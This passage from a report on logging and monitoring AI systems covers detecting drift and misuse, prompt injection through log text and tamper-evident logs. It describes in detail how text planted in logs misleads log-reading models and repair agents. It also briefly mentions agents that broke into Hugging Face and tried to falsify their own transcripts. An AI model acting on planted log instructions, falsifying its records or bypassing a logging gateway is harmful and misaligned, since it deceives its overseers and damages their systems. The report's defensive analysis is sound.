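*Provenance* is the record of where data came from, such as the account that sent a prompt or the clinic that supplied a letter. Suppose the hospital's weekly questions about overdoses rise from 40 to 100. If the extra 60 come from 30 nurses in the new poisons unit, the unit probably explains them. If 55 of them come from one account, all at night and from a device that account has never used before, the hospital should call the account's owner. Staff can make this comparison from metadata alone once software has counted the topics.

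Combined figures can hide a change that is visible when the data is separated by source. Kuppa and Le-Khac describe an intruder who takes over some of the sensors in an industrial plant and slowly changes their readings. If the readings from five of 100 temperature sensors each rise by ten degrees, the average rises by only half a degree, but a separate chart for each sensor would show the full rise.

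Knowing where training data came from also helps. Yang and colleagues describe a threat in which the operator of a malware classifier retrains it on recent files from sharing platforms, where anyone, including attackers, can upload files. A record of who uploaded each file would let the operator remove everything from a suspicious account and retrain. The attacker can respond by using many accounts, and Korycki and Krawczyk note that planted data is harder to detect when it comes from several sources.

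A provider that has identified some of the accounts can use their queries to find the rest. When Khilar gave the monitor 30% of a campaign's accounts, the monitor recovered 96 to 100% of the full set. The conditions were favourable, because the method was given the campaign's size and used thresholds set on the test data. Still, the result suggests that combining metadata and content works better than using either alone.

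Knowing where data came from helps investigators decide where to look, but data from a familiar source may still be part of an attack. A thief with a nurse's password uses a trusted account, and the doctored letter may come from a clinic that has supplied good letters for years. A change from a single source can also be innocent, such as when one ward adopts a new rule.

### Samples that people label

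Reading a sample of the changed data can often reveal the cause. A pharmacist would recognise medication lists in the long prompts, or notice that one prompt contains instructions to the assistant. It is hard to choose what to read, because there is rarely time to read much. Kuppa and Le-Khac estimate that analysts need eight hours to label 0.01% of a day's web data, or about 100 items out of a million. If one analyst can do this alone, each item takes about five minutes.

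Operators can select the items that look most unusual. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the 500 most drifted files were about 8% of the month's files in one dataset and 12% in the other, which is already a generous selection. But attackers can try to avoid being selected, as they did in those tests.

Attackers can't avoid selection in this way if the sample is random, but a random sample will probably miss a rare attack. If the hospital reads 200 of its 14,000 weekly chats, it has a 1.4% chance of including the one with the doctored letter. If 1% of chats have such letters, the chance of including at least one is about 87%. The hospital could divide its reading time between random chats and suspicious ones.

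Labels can also reveal that a model's errors have changed. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) studied panels of language models that answer questions together, with some members acting as adversaries. In each of two labelled periods, it measured how often each member gave each possible answer when a particular answer was correct, and then compared the periods. The difference was 0.033 on clean data and 0.036 when a member's hostile behaviour affected a tenth of the second period, which are too close to tell apart. When the hostile behaviour affected a fifth of the period, the difference was 0.074.

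But this measurement doesn't identify the cause, because a faulty update could make a member's answers worse in the same way. Even a person reading the text may not be able to tell, because a question about lethal doses reads the same whether a doctor or a thief typed it. The reader also needs to know which account sent it.

### Too many false alerts

Operators can also run classifiers that check each request directly for misuse or prompt injection. These classifiers don't need a baseline, but hostile requests are so rare that even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alerts.

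Suppose a service receives one million requests a day, of which 100 are hostile. Its classifier detects 95% of the hostile requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It produces 95 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones (1% × 999,900), so fewer than one alert in 100 is true. For half the alerts to be true, the classifier could produce only 95 false ones, a false-positive rate of about 0.01% (95 / 999,900). The table assumes that an analyst can check 100 alerts a day.

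| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% | 501 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 101 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% | 11 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% | 2 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% | 1 |

The first row is plausible. Brown and colleagues report that in a test, their ordinary monitor caught essentially all attacks that stayed within one session, at a false-positive rate of 5% per session. An operator could choose a stricter threshold, but would then miss more attacks. The hospital has an easier task because it is small. At a false-positive rate of 1%, its 2,000 daily chats would produce 20 false alerts, which one person could check in under two hours.

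An operator can estimate a deployed classifier's false-positive rate without reading any requests. Almost all requests are harmless, so the rate can't be much higher than the share of requests the classifier flags. The detection rate is much harder to measure, since nobody knows how many attacks the classifier missed. Alarms that cover a whole week also take a long time to test. Khilar notes that 24 weeks without a false alarm are still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 12%.

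Counting flags per account can remove most false alerts. Suppose each of 50,000 accounts sends 20 requests a day, and five of them send all the hostile ones. With the 1% classifier, staff investigate only accounts with at least five flags in a day. If the classifier's mistakes are independent, only about one honest account across the whole service reaches five flags every two weeks, while the hostile accounts almost always reach five each day. But mistakes tend to repeat, so a security company that asks about attacks all day would reach five every day. An attacker who sends one request from each of 100 accounts would never reach five on any of them, so the operator would have to look for groups of accounts instead.

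A second, slower classifier can check what the first one flags. If it also had a 1% false-positive rate and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would reduce 10,000 false alerts to 100 and keep about 90 of the 95 true ones. But two models that read the same text may make the same mistakes.

### What each signal needs from the log

The three views of what to record differ mainly on stored text. The table separates what operators need to raise an alarm from what they need to find the cause.

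| Signal | To raise the alarm | To find the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Type of drift | Measured features and correct answers | Sample of the text, if the data is text |
| Repeated similar queries | Recent hashes or embeddings, and the model's scores | The flagged queries |
| Groups of accounts | Account identifiers and embeddings, or stored suspicious sessions in the design by Brown and colleagues | Some of the group's sessions |
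| Provenance | Account, device, supplier and time | The suspicious document, if there is one |
| Labelled samples | Text of the sampled entries | The same text, with the account |
| Misuse classifiers | A score for each request, computed as it arrives | The flagged requests |

Most alarms can work without a permanent store of transcripts, which supports the argument for storing less data, and software can compute many of them without anyone reading the text. Stored embeddings still need as much protection as the text, though. Finding the cause of an alarm usually requires someone to read a small part of the content, so a hospital that keeps text only after an alarm may not have the part it needs.

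### Handling an unexplained change

An operator can keep both a fixed baseline and a renewed one. A change that raises an alarm only against the fixed baseline was probably slow, while one that raises an alarm against both was probably sudden. Zhang and colleagues suggest a trusted "golden" reference for this purpose, built from training data or from examples that people have checked. The operator should store it where the software that retrains the model can't change it, and require a second person to approve any replacement.

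Khilar's results show that one baseline isn't enough. Thresholds set once on early data caused false alarms in 12% of later weeks, although the target was 1%. When thresholds were set on data from the preceding eight weeks, an attacker who built up a campaign during those weeks sharply reduced every detector's detection rate, in two cases almost to zero.

The operator should also hold suspicious data out of retraining until someone has checked a sample. This includes user ratings if the system learns from them. Each check needs a deadline, because a classifier that never learns from unusual data will become less accurate as honest customers change their behavior.

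A good score on a validation set (labelled examples kept aside to test a model) doesn't prove that the retrained model is safe. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) describes an attack that planted a rare cue in Telegram messages used for training. Adding the cue to other messages later fooled the model up to 88% of the time, while its accuracy on validation data improved. The clean validation data never contained the cue, so testing on it couldn't reveal the problem. Comparing the features the model relied on before and after the attack did reveal it.

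For language models, *SilentCall* (2026) proposes comparing the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Agents trained to make hidden tool calls scored about the same on standard tests as clean ones, but their weights had moved further from the original model's. As a baseline, *SilentCall* used a second model trained on the same data without the poisoned half. An operator doesn't know which data is poisoned, but it could train one model with the suspicious batch and one without, and compare both with the current model. Legitimate new data would also move the weights, so a difference would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove an attack.

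The operator needs a record of its own changes so that it can rule them out. The log should show when and in which parts of the organisation each model version, system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), safety filter and retrieval source came into use. A version number or hash is enough to date a change, so the record doesn't need any user's text. The hospital can also introduce an update on half of its wards first. If tool calls then rise only on those wards, the update is probably the cause, but an equal rise on all wards needs another explanation.

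An explanation should fit the timing, size and location of the change. A poisons unit that opened in March can't explain overdose questions that began to rise in January. Even an explanation that fits may be wrong, because an attacker might wait for a big update to hide behind. Zhang and colleagues recommend flagging a sudden rise in a particular kind of request when nothing operational explains the rise. The hospital should treat such a rise as a possible security incident, pause automatic deletion for the affected records, stop retraining on them and leave the fixed baseline unchanged. Staff can then check accounts and suppliers before they open any chats, and read only those from the accounts or letters where the change is concentrated.

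## Whether the log itself can be trusted

When the hospital's staff check which accounts sent the suspicious chats, they rely on the log being accurate. An attacker who can add false entries or change existing ones can lead them to investigate the wrong person. People who want to record everything treat each extra entry as extra evidence, but those who want to record less answer that it is also one more thing for attackers to forge, erase or steal.

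### Entries that attackers write

Attackers don't need to break into a log to write in it. A program that records failed logins, for example, records whatever user names strangers type. In *log forging*, an attacker uses this to create false entries. Suppose the hospital's login page writes one line for each failed attempt, ending with the user name. An attacker enters a "user name" that contains a line break, followed by text laid out like a log entry. The log then shows two lines:

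- 09:14:07 Login failed, user: guest
- 09:14:08 Nightly backup completed, no errors

An attacker can type a whole log line that looks the same as a genuine entry. *Towards Secure Logging* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an example of this to show how forged entries can mislead anomaly detectors and security monitors.

Programmers can reliably prevent a user name from spilling into the next log entry. Their software can replace line breaks with visible codes before it writes an entry, or store each value in its own labelled field. But these methods protect only the boundaries between entries. A language model that reads the log also reads the text inside the fields, so that text can still influence it.

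### When a language model reads the log

Researchers increasingly use language models to read logs that are too long for people. In *LLM4Log*, Ma, Yang and Chen (2026) found 145 papers on the practice from 2020 to 2025, with sharp rises in 2024 and 2025. Most use the models to spot anomalies or sort entries into standard forms, but a growing share use them to explain what went wrong. When a model reads a log, any text that a stranger has managed to get into it becomes part of the model's prompt and may contain a prompt injection.

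Decoys add to the danger. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that a fake storage folder set up to attract intruders also gives them a place to write text that a defender is likely to read.

Google's Gemini Cloud Assist, which answers customers' questions about their cloud logs, could be manipulated by text that an attacker had planted in those logs. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes an attack in which an outsider sends a web request with instructions hidden in the field that normally names the visitor's browser. When the customer later asks about recent activity, the assistant reads the instructions and can include a convincing phishing link in its answer. The customer would see the attacker's text only after opening the full details.

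The security firm Tenable demonstrated the attack on a mock victim, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gemini Trifecta Highlights Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection*. Tenable told Google in December 2024, and Google reported a fix in March 2025. The assistant no longer turns web addresses in its log summaries into clickable links. This blocks the easiest way to harm the customer, but planted text could presumably still distort the rest of a summary.

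Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often such distortion works. They created artificial log entries that recorded attacks such as password guessing, planted an instruction in each, and gave them to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. They counted an instruction as successful if the model called the entry harmless, left the recorded attack out of its summary or advised doing nothing.

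The tests covered four kinds of planted text. Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions rarely worked, and text disguised as encoded data never did. False claims of authority, such as a note supposedly from the security team, worked best when the model had to label entries. When it had to write summaries, the most effective text imitated the end of the log and then gave a reassuring verdict. The table gives success rates for these two combinations and the average over all attacks and tasks.

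| Defence | False authority, labelling | False ending, summarising | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 26.6% |
| Telling the model that marked fields are untrusted data | 15% | 75% | 17.3% |
| The same, and removing suspicious phrases | 22% | 27% | 13.2% |
| Marked fields, and limiting the model to fixed answers | 33% | 38% | 11.8% |

The averages make the defences look better than they are, because they include the two kinds of text that an attacker would soon abandon. With fixed answers, the best attack on each task still succeeded 20% to 38% of the time. Newer models may do better or worse. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulator from the results of earlier studies, and it predicted that plain orders would make an undefended model mislabel 92% of the attacks, but the real model mislabelled none.

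### Agents that act on what they read

A misleading summary can delay the response to an attack, but an agent that can repair servers may be tricked into carrying out the attack itself. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested agents that investigate faults in computer systems and propose or apply repairs. An attacker with no password or inside knowledge sent faulty requests to three test applications, which logged errors containing the attacker's text. The text gave a plausible cause for the errors and a harmful remedy, such as replacing a program with an older version that has known security flaws.

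In 180 trials with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the agents adopted the attacker's remedy about 90% of the time. Pasquini and colleagues used another language model to judge success and found no mistakes in its verdicts on the 20 trials they checked by hand. The attack still succeeded about 80% of the time against the hardest target, a hotel-booking application that logged only the addresses of requests, even though the logging software had garbled much of the text.

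The agents usually recognised ordinary prompt injections, which try to give the model a different task. Here the attacker offered them a quick solution to the task they already had. Some agents added true details to the false explanation, such as the exact version of the server software, which would make it more convincing to an engineer who had to approve the repair.

Neat formatting doesn't stop this attack, because the planted text stays inside its field. Pasquini and colleagues instead built a filter that removes the text outsiders can control, so the agent never sees it. They report that it blocked the attacks without making the agents less effective, since repairing a server rarely depends on what its users typed. The hospital could use such a filter on its server logs but not on its chat log, where the nurses' words and the clinics' letters are the evidence.

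The hospital has to limit the damage a model can do if the chat log misleads it. *A2AS* (2025) describes a planted log entry that spreads from a log-collecting agent to agents that can change systems. It recommends giving such agents read-only access to logs and a short list of permitted commands, and marking raw log text as data. A model that checks the hospital's chats needs no access to email or patient records, and without that access it could not follow a planted instruction to send them somewhere.

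*Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) describes a way to reduce how much log text the model reads. The model reads sample lines and writes a small program that searches the log for what the analyst wants. The prompt tells the model to treat the samples only as examples of the format. The paper calls its safeguards defence in depth rather than a guarantee, because a crafted line could still lead the model to write a program that looks correct but returns the wrong entries.

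Someone also has to check the model's conclusions against the original log fields. Pandey and Bhujang recommend making the model cite the fields that support its conclusion whenever it classifies an event as harmless. If it labels a login as coming from a ward computer, for instance, ordinary software can compare the recorded network address with the hospital's list. They also want a person to review serious alerts before anyone closes them.

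### Detecting changes with a hash chain

An intruder with an administrator's password can also alter or delete genuine entries. Most tools for recording agents' work would not reveal the changes. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) reviewed the documentation of eleven such tools in June 2026 and found none that could prove its stored records were unaltered. AWS signs summaries of its log of customers' API calls, but the summaries don't cover the text of prompts and replies.

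A *tamper-evident log* lets people detect later changes and deletions. The simplest design is a *hash chain*, in which each stored hash covers the new entry and the previous hash:

h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

H is the hash function, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same hash. If an intruder edits entry 3, the stored h₃ no longer matches it. If the intruder corrects h₃, then h₄ no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. Deleting an entry or swapping two breaks the chain in the same way.

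An intruder who controls the server can alter an entry and recompute every later hash, which might take a minute for a million entries. The hospital should therefore regularly send the latest hash to someone the intruder can't reach, such as its auditor. If the auditor receives a hash every hour on the hour, an intruder who breaks in at 14:20 can still rewrite the entries since 14:00. Any change to earlier entries would produce a hash that differs from the auditor's copy.

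### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

To check an old entry in this chain, the auditor needs every entry that follows it, which could mean reading hundreds of thousands of other patients' chats. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, the software combines the hashes of entries 1 and 2 into one hash and the hashes of entries 3 and 4 into another. It then combines these two into one hash called the root, which the hospital gives to the auditor.

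To prove that entry 3 belongs to the log, the hospital shows the auditor that entry, the hash of entry 4 and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. The auditor recomputes the root and compares it with the copy on file. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of one million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

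*Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof. It also cites Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that uses Merkle trees and now covers billions of the certificates websites use to prove their identity.

With a Merkle tree, the hospital could show a court what its assistant told Mrs Lind's nurse without disclosing any other chat. It could also delete the text of one chat and still prove the others, because the tree contains only hashes. But the hospital should add a random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who suspected that a short entry contained a bed number and a drug could hash every likely combination until one matched.

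### False and missing entries

Hash chains and Merkle trees cannot prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If a fault makes the assistant's software record a completed interaction check that never ran, the hash will protect the false entry as it would a true one. Seyedkazemi Ardebili concedes that whoever holds his system's signing key can sign a false record, and that no later check will detect it.

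*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) accepts a limit that Schneier and Kelsey set out in 1999. Once an intruder has fully taken over a computer, nobody can trust what the computer writes, so a tamper-evident log can protect only the entries written before the takeover.

These methods also can't prove that the software logged every event, so a reader who sees only a valid signature won't notice if some are missing. In ten test scenarios, NovaFabric recorded every expected model call and every tool call made through a standard interface, but only about 65% of all the evidence the scenarios were supposed to produce, because it doesn't yet cover some kinds of event.

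Operators can look for gaps by comparing records from different systems. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking the events a client program sent against those the analytics system received. The hospital could likewise compare the assistant's log of interaction checks with the drug database's own list of queries. If the database recorded 410 queries on a day when the assistant's log shows 402, staff should find out who or what made the other eight.

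### Keeping the recorder away from the agent

Some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were interested in falsifying their own transcripts. An agent that keeps its own log can omit or misdescribe a step, and a hash chain would then preserve the false account. The operator can instead log each tool call as it passes through the gateway, where the agent cannot edit the log.

Each entry in Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder contains the action the model proposed, the safety rules that software applied to it, any human approval, the command that ran, and its result. It also contains the software versions, the identity of any other agent that delegated the task, and hashes of the documents the agent had read. In the case of the doctored letter, an investigator could see which document the assistant had retrieved before it tried to send the ward's records, and could then look for the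 stored copy.

The recorder leaves out the model's chain of thought. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider it too private and too variable between models, and note that providers' contracts may forbid customers from logging it. An operator who may need the reasoning for an investigation, as in the Hugging Face case, has to store it separately and accept the added risk.

An agent that finds a way around the gateway leaves no entry in the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that a later version could run the gateway in a trusted execution environment, so that outsiders could verify that nobody had modified its software. This would make the gateway harder to bypass, but not impossible.

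### What tamper evidence costs

The protection adds little overhead. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested five versions of their recorder, mainly on artificial records of an agent's work. The table shows four of these versions. A *fork* is a second, internally consistent version of the log, such as an intruder would produce by changing the log and recomputing every hash.

| Version | Typical time per event | Size per event | Edits and deletions detected | Forks detected |
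|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20 microseconds | 272 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| With a hash chain | 48 microseconds | 477 bytes | 90% | 0% |
| With a Merkle tree as well | 49 microseconds | 512 bytes | 100% | 0% |
| With the root also lodged outside | 48 microseconds | 512 bytes | 100% | 100% |

The hash chain's 90% detection rate comes from a test in which researchers tampered with ten chosen positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The chain missed only the change to the last entry, which had no later hash to expose it, so the figure doesn't mean that one change in ten would normally escape. The forks column matters more against a capable intruder, because only the version with an outside copy detected any forks.

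Storage increases by less than 250 bytes per event, partly because the recorder uses more detailed entries. The full version was occasionally much slower, at about 30 milliseconds, when it had to sign a new root, which an operator can do in the background.

*AuditWeave* (2026) reports that its hash-chained recording took 93 times as long as adding items to a plain list in memory, but still handled about 44,600 events a second on one processor core, or about 0.02 milliseconds per event. A language model typically takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds for one step, so a user wouldn't notice the delay.

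Lodging the root with an auditor costs little, because the auditor needs to store only 32 bytes each time. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead use a public blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. They estimate that publishing one root for every 100 events would cost $2.30 for 100,000 events on a low-cost network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. They think this is worthwhile mainly for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral party. They think a hash chain and storage that nobody can overwrite are enough for internal audits.

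A lodged hash can reveal that someone has deleted the log, but it can't restore it. To restore the log, the operator needs a second copy on another machine, and a thief can steal that copy too. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends keeping identifiers, hashes and labels in the records, with pointers to the full content, because logging everything in full becomes expensive. The hospital could copy these small records widely and keep the full text in one or two well-guarded places.

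### Gateways that hold the keys

Organisations that use several AI providers often send all their requests through one gateway program, which makes it a convenient place to log prompts. The gateway also has to hold the keys to the organisation's provider accounts, so an intruder may get both the conversations and the means to run models at the organisation's expense.

*Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* (2026), by the security firm Wiz, describes sustained attacks on decoy servers that Wiz set up to run popular AI programs, including the gateway LiteLLM. Some intruders extracted the gateway's master key from the running program's memory, where an ordinary search for password files would not find it. In the same sessions, they checked which company's model was behind the gateway, which Wiz says helps them decide whether to steal the key, use the models or move on.

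These attacks show that some attackers know this software well. One flaw in LiteLLM gave a visitor access to its connected tools after a failed identity check. Another let attackers run their own commands through a function for testing new tools. Since the servers were decoys, the attacks don't show how many real gateways intruders have entered or whether they copied prompts there.

Attackers used that second flaw to install a cryptocurrency-mining program, then deleted the installation files. The test still appeared to succeed, so an administrator reading only the gateway's account of it would have seen nothing wrong. In other attacks, intruders got an AI agent to run a short command and then fetched the harmful code from a public website, which kept it out of the application's logs.

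Wiz advises operators to monitor which programs start other programs, since an AI server that suddenly opens a shell is suspicious whatever its own log contains. It also recommends requiring a login on every AI service, restricting what the gateway can reach and installing security updates quickly. An operator could also reduce the damage by sending logged prompts to a separate system that holds no provider keys, and by letting the gateway add entries there but not read them. An intruder in the gateway could still copy new prompts as they arrived, but could not read those already stored.

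### Suppliers that analyse usage

Many operators send records to outside companies that track errors, costs or visitors' behaviour. Tools for tracing AI agents, such as LangSmith and Langfuse, capture prompts and tool calls, so a breach at a company that hosts one could expose its customers' conversations. A single careless supplier can reveal a lot, as chat databases left open to the public have already shown.

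OpenAI had a milder incident in November 2025 involving Mixpanel, a company it used to study activity on the website for its API customers. Mixpanel discovered on 9 November that an intruder had exported some of its data, and gave OpenAI a copy of the affected records on 25 November. Mixpanel blamed a phishing campaign by text message, according to TechNadu's *Mixpanel Breach Exposes Limited OpenAI API User Analytics Data*.

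OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists what the stolen records may have contained:

- names and email addresses
- approximate locations, such as a city
- browsers and operating systems
- the websites people had come from
- user or organisation identifiers

According to OpenAI, the intruder did not get any chats, prompts, replies, API usage data, passwords, API keys, payment details or government identity documents. The company first described the affected people as API users, then clarified in December that they also included a limited number of ChatGPT users who had contacted its help centre or logged in to the API website. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its suppliers.

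The incident supports the case for recording less, since Mixpanel held no prompts to steal. But OpenAI warned that criminals could use the stolen names, addresses and account identifiers to write convincing phishing messages, and a customer who fell for one might give away the password that protects their chats. An analytics supplier can count visits with random identifiers and usually doesn't need names or email addresses.

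### Flaws in the code that writes the log

Even a well-protected log can leak secrets or admit false entries if programmers make mistakes in the code that writes it. Such mistakes can also do harm beyond the log, and Yuan and colleagues cite Log4Shell, a flaw discovered in 2021 in a widely used logging library. Attackers could use it to take control of servers by getting them to log a certain kind of text.

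Yuan and colleagues examined 949 reports of logging problems in public software projects. They kept 101 security problems from 63 projects, each with a known solution, and sorted them into four categories and ten more specific patterns. They then tested whether language models could identify the problems from the code and repair them.

Average accuracy across the categories ranged from 12.9% to 52.5%, depending on the model and the information it received. DeepSeek-V3 scored highest, when the researchers gave it a short description of the issue. Without that description, which a programmer searching for unknown flaws wouldn't have, it scored 41.6%. Longer explanations sometimes made the models perform worse, and the models repaired flaws less reliably than they diagnosed them.

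The models were best at finding code that logs sensitive information directly, such as a line that writes out a password, and one scored 85.7% on this. Most scored below 20% on faulty redaction, where the code tries to hide a secret but doesn't fully succeed. Operators who rely on redaction are therefore likely to miss its failures if they leave the code review to a model. Newer models may do better, but the hospital can also test the redaction directly by entering a fake patient name and a fake password in a trial chat, causing an error partway through, and then searching the log, the gateway and every supplier's copy for both.

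## How long to keep records and who may read them

Wherever that search finds the fake patient, the hospital is probably storing real patients' data too. It has to decide when to delete each copy and who may open it until then. The AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping logs, while data-protection law requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need. A system can usually comply with both laws, but rarely if it keeps everything in one log with one deletion date.

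### The duty to keep

The AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the systems' automatically generated logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and for at least six months. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, covers providers, and Article 26(6), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, covers deployers. Neither article sets a maximum period.

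Each organisation has to keep only the logs under its control. If the assistant runs on its supplier's servers, the supplier may hold the whole log and the hospital none of it. If each holds a part, each must keep its own, and they should agree in their contract who keeps what. Many financial institutions must also keep these logs with the documents that financial services law already requires, so a bank may have to keep a credit-scoring log for much longer than six months.

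Under both articles, the minimum applies unless other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. The Digital Omnibus restated the priority of data-protection law in July 2026. According to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, the AI Act does not affect the EU's general data-protection rules, apart from two narrow exceptions.

### The duty to delete

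Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), contains two principles that limit logs. *Data minimisation* means that personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. *Storage limitation* means that an organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. The organisation must also be able to show that it complies.

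Ireland's Data Protection Commission interprets these principles strictly. Its *Principles of Data Protection* says organisations should process personal data only if they could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means, and should limit storage to a strict minimum. If a code showing that the interaction check ran is enough to monitor the assistant's safety, the hospital can't easily justify keeping a note about Mrs Lind's overdose for the same purpose.

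Article 17 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* lets people demand that an organisation erase data about them, for example when it no longer needs the data. Mrs Lind could make this demand even though she never used the assistant. The hospital could keep the data it needs to meet a duty under EU or national law, or to bring or defend a legal claim, but it would have to delete the rest.

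The GDPR may change. A 2026 compromise text from the Council of the European Union covers, among other things, pseudonymised data that an organisation passes to someone who could still identify the people in it. This could affect operators that send redacted logs to outside suppliers.

### Where the duties conflict

The European Commission's text of Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record "events relevant for" certain purposes. The record of an event need not include every word of a chat. The hospital could keep a record of each interaction check for six months and delete the surrounding conversation after a week.

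But the duty to keep logs covers whatever the system records automatically under Article 12. If the supplier writes full prompts into that log, the hospital would apparently have to keep the prompts for six months too, unless data-protection law required earlier deletion. The supplier can avoid this by designing the system to store events separately from text.

The German data-protection blog datenschutz-notizen points out that the six-month minimum can help an organisation show that it needs to keep its logs, although the organisation must still consider what data they contain. The minimum can't justify keeping logs for longer than six months. It also doesn't apply to systems outside the high-risk class, or to high-risk systems until the postponed articles take effect, so their operators have to justify even the first six months by their own needs.

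A harder conflict arises when an inspector needs the text itself to understand what the system did. Event codes may not show why the assistant tried to send a ward's records to an outside address. The hospital could keep the doctored letter in the patient's file, where it has its own retention period, and put only its hash in the log. This doesn't work for the nurse's prompts, which exist only in the log.

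### Spain's guide to records

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to these articles, which it planned to update after the Digital Omnibus. The guide advises organisations to start with their list of risks and decide, for each measure that reduces a risk, whether they need evidence of a particular event. They should design a record only after that, with a purpose, a scope, a set of fields and a person responsible for it. AESIA says defining the scope helps avoid collecting unnecessary information.

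One of its examples is a system that gives insulin to diabetic patients. Its record contains the time, type and amount of each dose, the blood glucose before and after, any alerts, and interactions with other treatments. This information is very sensitive, but the designers can list nearly all of it in advance. A similar record for the hospital's assistant would show which drugs it compared, what the check found and whether the nurse saw the warning, but would not mention the patient's knee or her overdose.

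The guide doesn't settle how much of a chat to keep, because none of its three examples is a chat system. People who want full transcripts could fairly cite two parts of it. It lists input data and outputs among the common contents of a record, and for a system that helps choose employees for promotion, it includes assessors' comments and the reasons for decisions.

AESIA also says that someone must authorise and document every deletion, and that nobody may destroy records involved in legal proceedings until their deletion is authorised. A manager could probably meet the first requirement by approving a deletion rule rather than each chat's deletion, while software records what it deleted each night and under which version of the rule.

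### The New York Times case

A lawsuit can override an operator's deletion schedule. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, and it objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments.

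OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days, but the company still had to keep the logs it had already saved. According to OpenAI, the order did not affect API customers with zero data retention.

The parties then argued over how many chats OpenAI had to hand over. According to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, the news publishers first asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of a sample of 20 million. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample for keywords and hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' works. Judge Wang rejected this in November, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. Lee describes the sample as 0.5% of OpenAI's logs, which implies a total of 4 billion chats, but also says that OpenAI had preserved tens of billions.

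OpenAI argued that chats without the plaintiffs' works were irrelevant and that producing them would needlessly invade users' privacy. It stressed that each log contained a whole conversation. According to *Un juge fédéral de New York a confirmé une ordonnance obligeant OpenAI*, a French article based on a Bloomberg report, the company compared listening to an entire private discussion with catching five seconds of it.

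The publishers wanted the full sample, and Judge Wang found that even unrelated chats could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. That defence depends partly on whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the original works, which a search for copied passages wouldn't show. Judge Stein called users' privacy interests sincere, but found them sufficiently protected by the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and an existing order that restricts how the parties may use the evidence. He also noted that users had submitted their chats voluntarily and that courts don't have to choose the least intrusive way to obtain evidence.

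Those safeguards are weaker than they sound, because readers can often identify a writer from the text even after software has removed the names. The restrictions on use still matter, since the court has not published the sample.

*News outlets ask judge to sanction OpenAI in copyright case* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 9 July 2026 that the publishers had asked the court to punish OpenAI for hiding evidence. They accused it of deleting ChatGPT logs and concealing for two years that it could search for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. The sanctions could stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats in its defence, according to *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026). In August OpenAI denied that it had violated the preservation order or misrepresented its search tools.

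*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the parties were still waiting for a summary judgment, a ruling without a full trial, on 2 November. The litigation was still under way on 20 November, according to *Dems Say DOJ Flouted Procedure With OpenAI MDL Letter* (Weld, 2026).

In another case, a court ordered chats to be made public. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) describes lawsuits over a February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which the attacker killed eight people. The plaintiffs say OpenAI should have warned the police about the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI asked the court to keep the conversations sealed, citing a police investigation, privacy in British Columbia and a US law on stored communications. On 3 December the judge ordered most of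 the material into the public record, but kept instructions for making weapons and one name sealed.

A US court order to preserve chats may also conflict with the GDPR. Article 17's exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member state law, so a European operator would need another ground for keeping the chats, perhaps the exception for legal claims.
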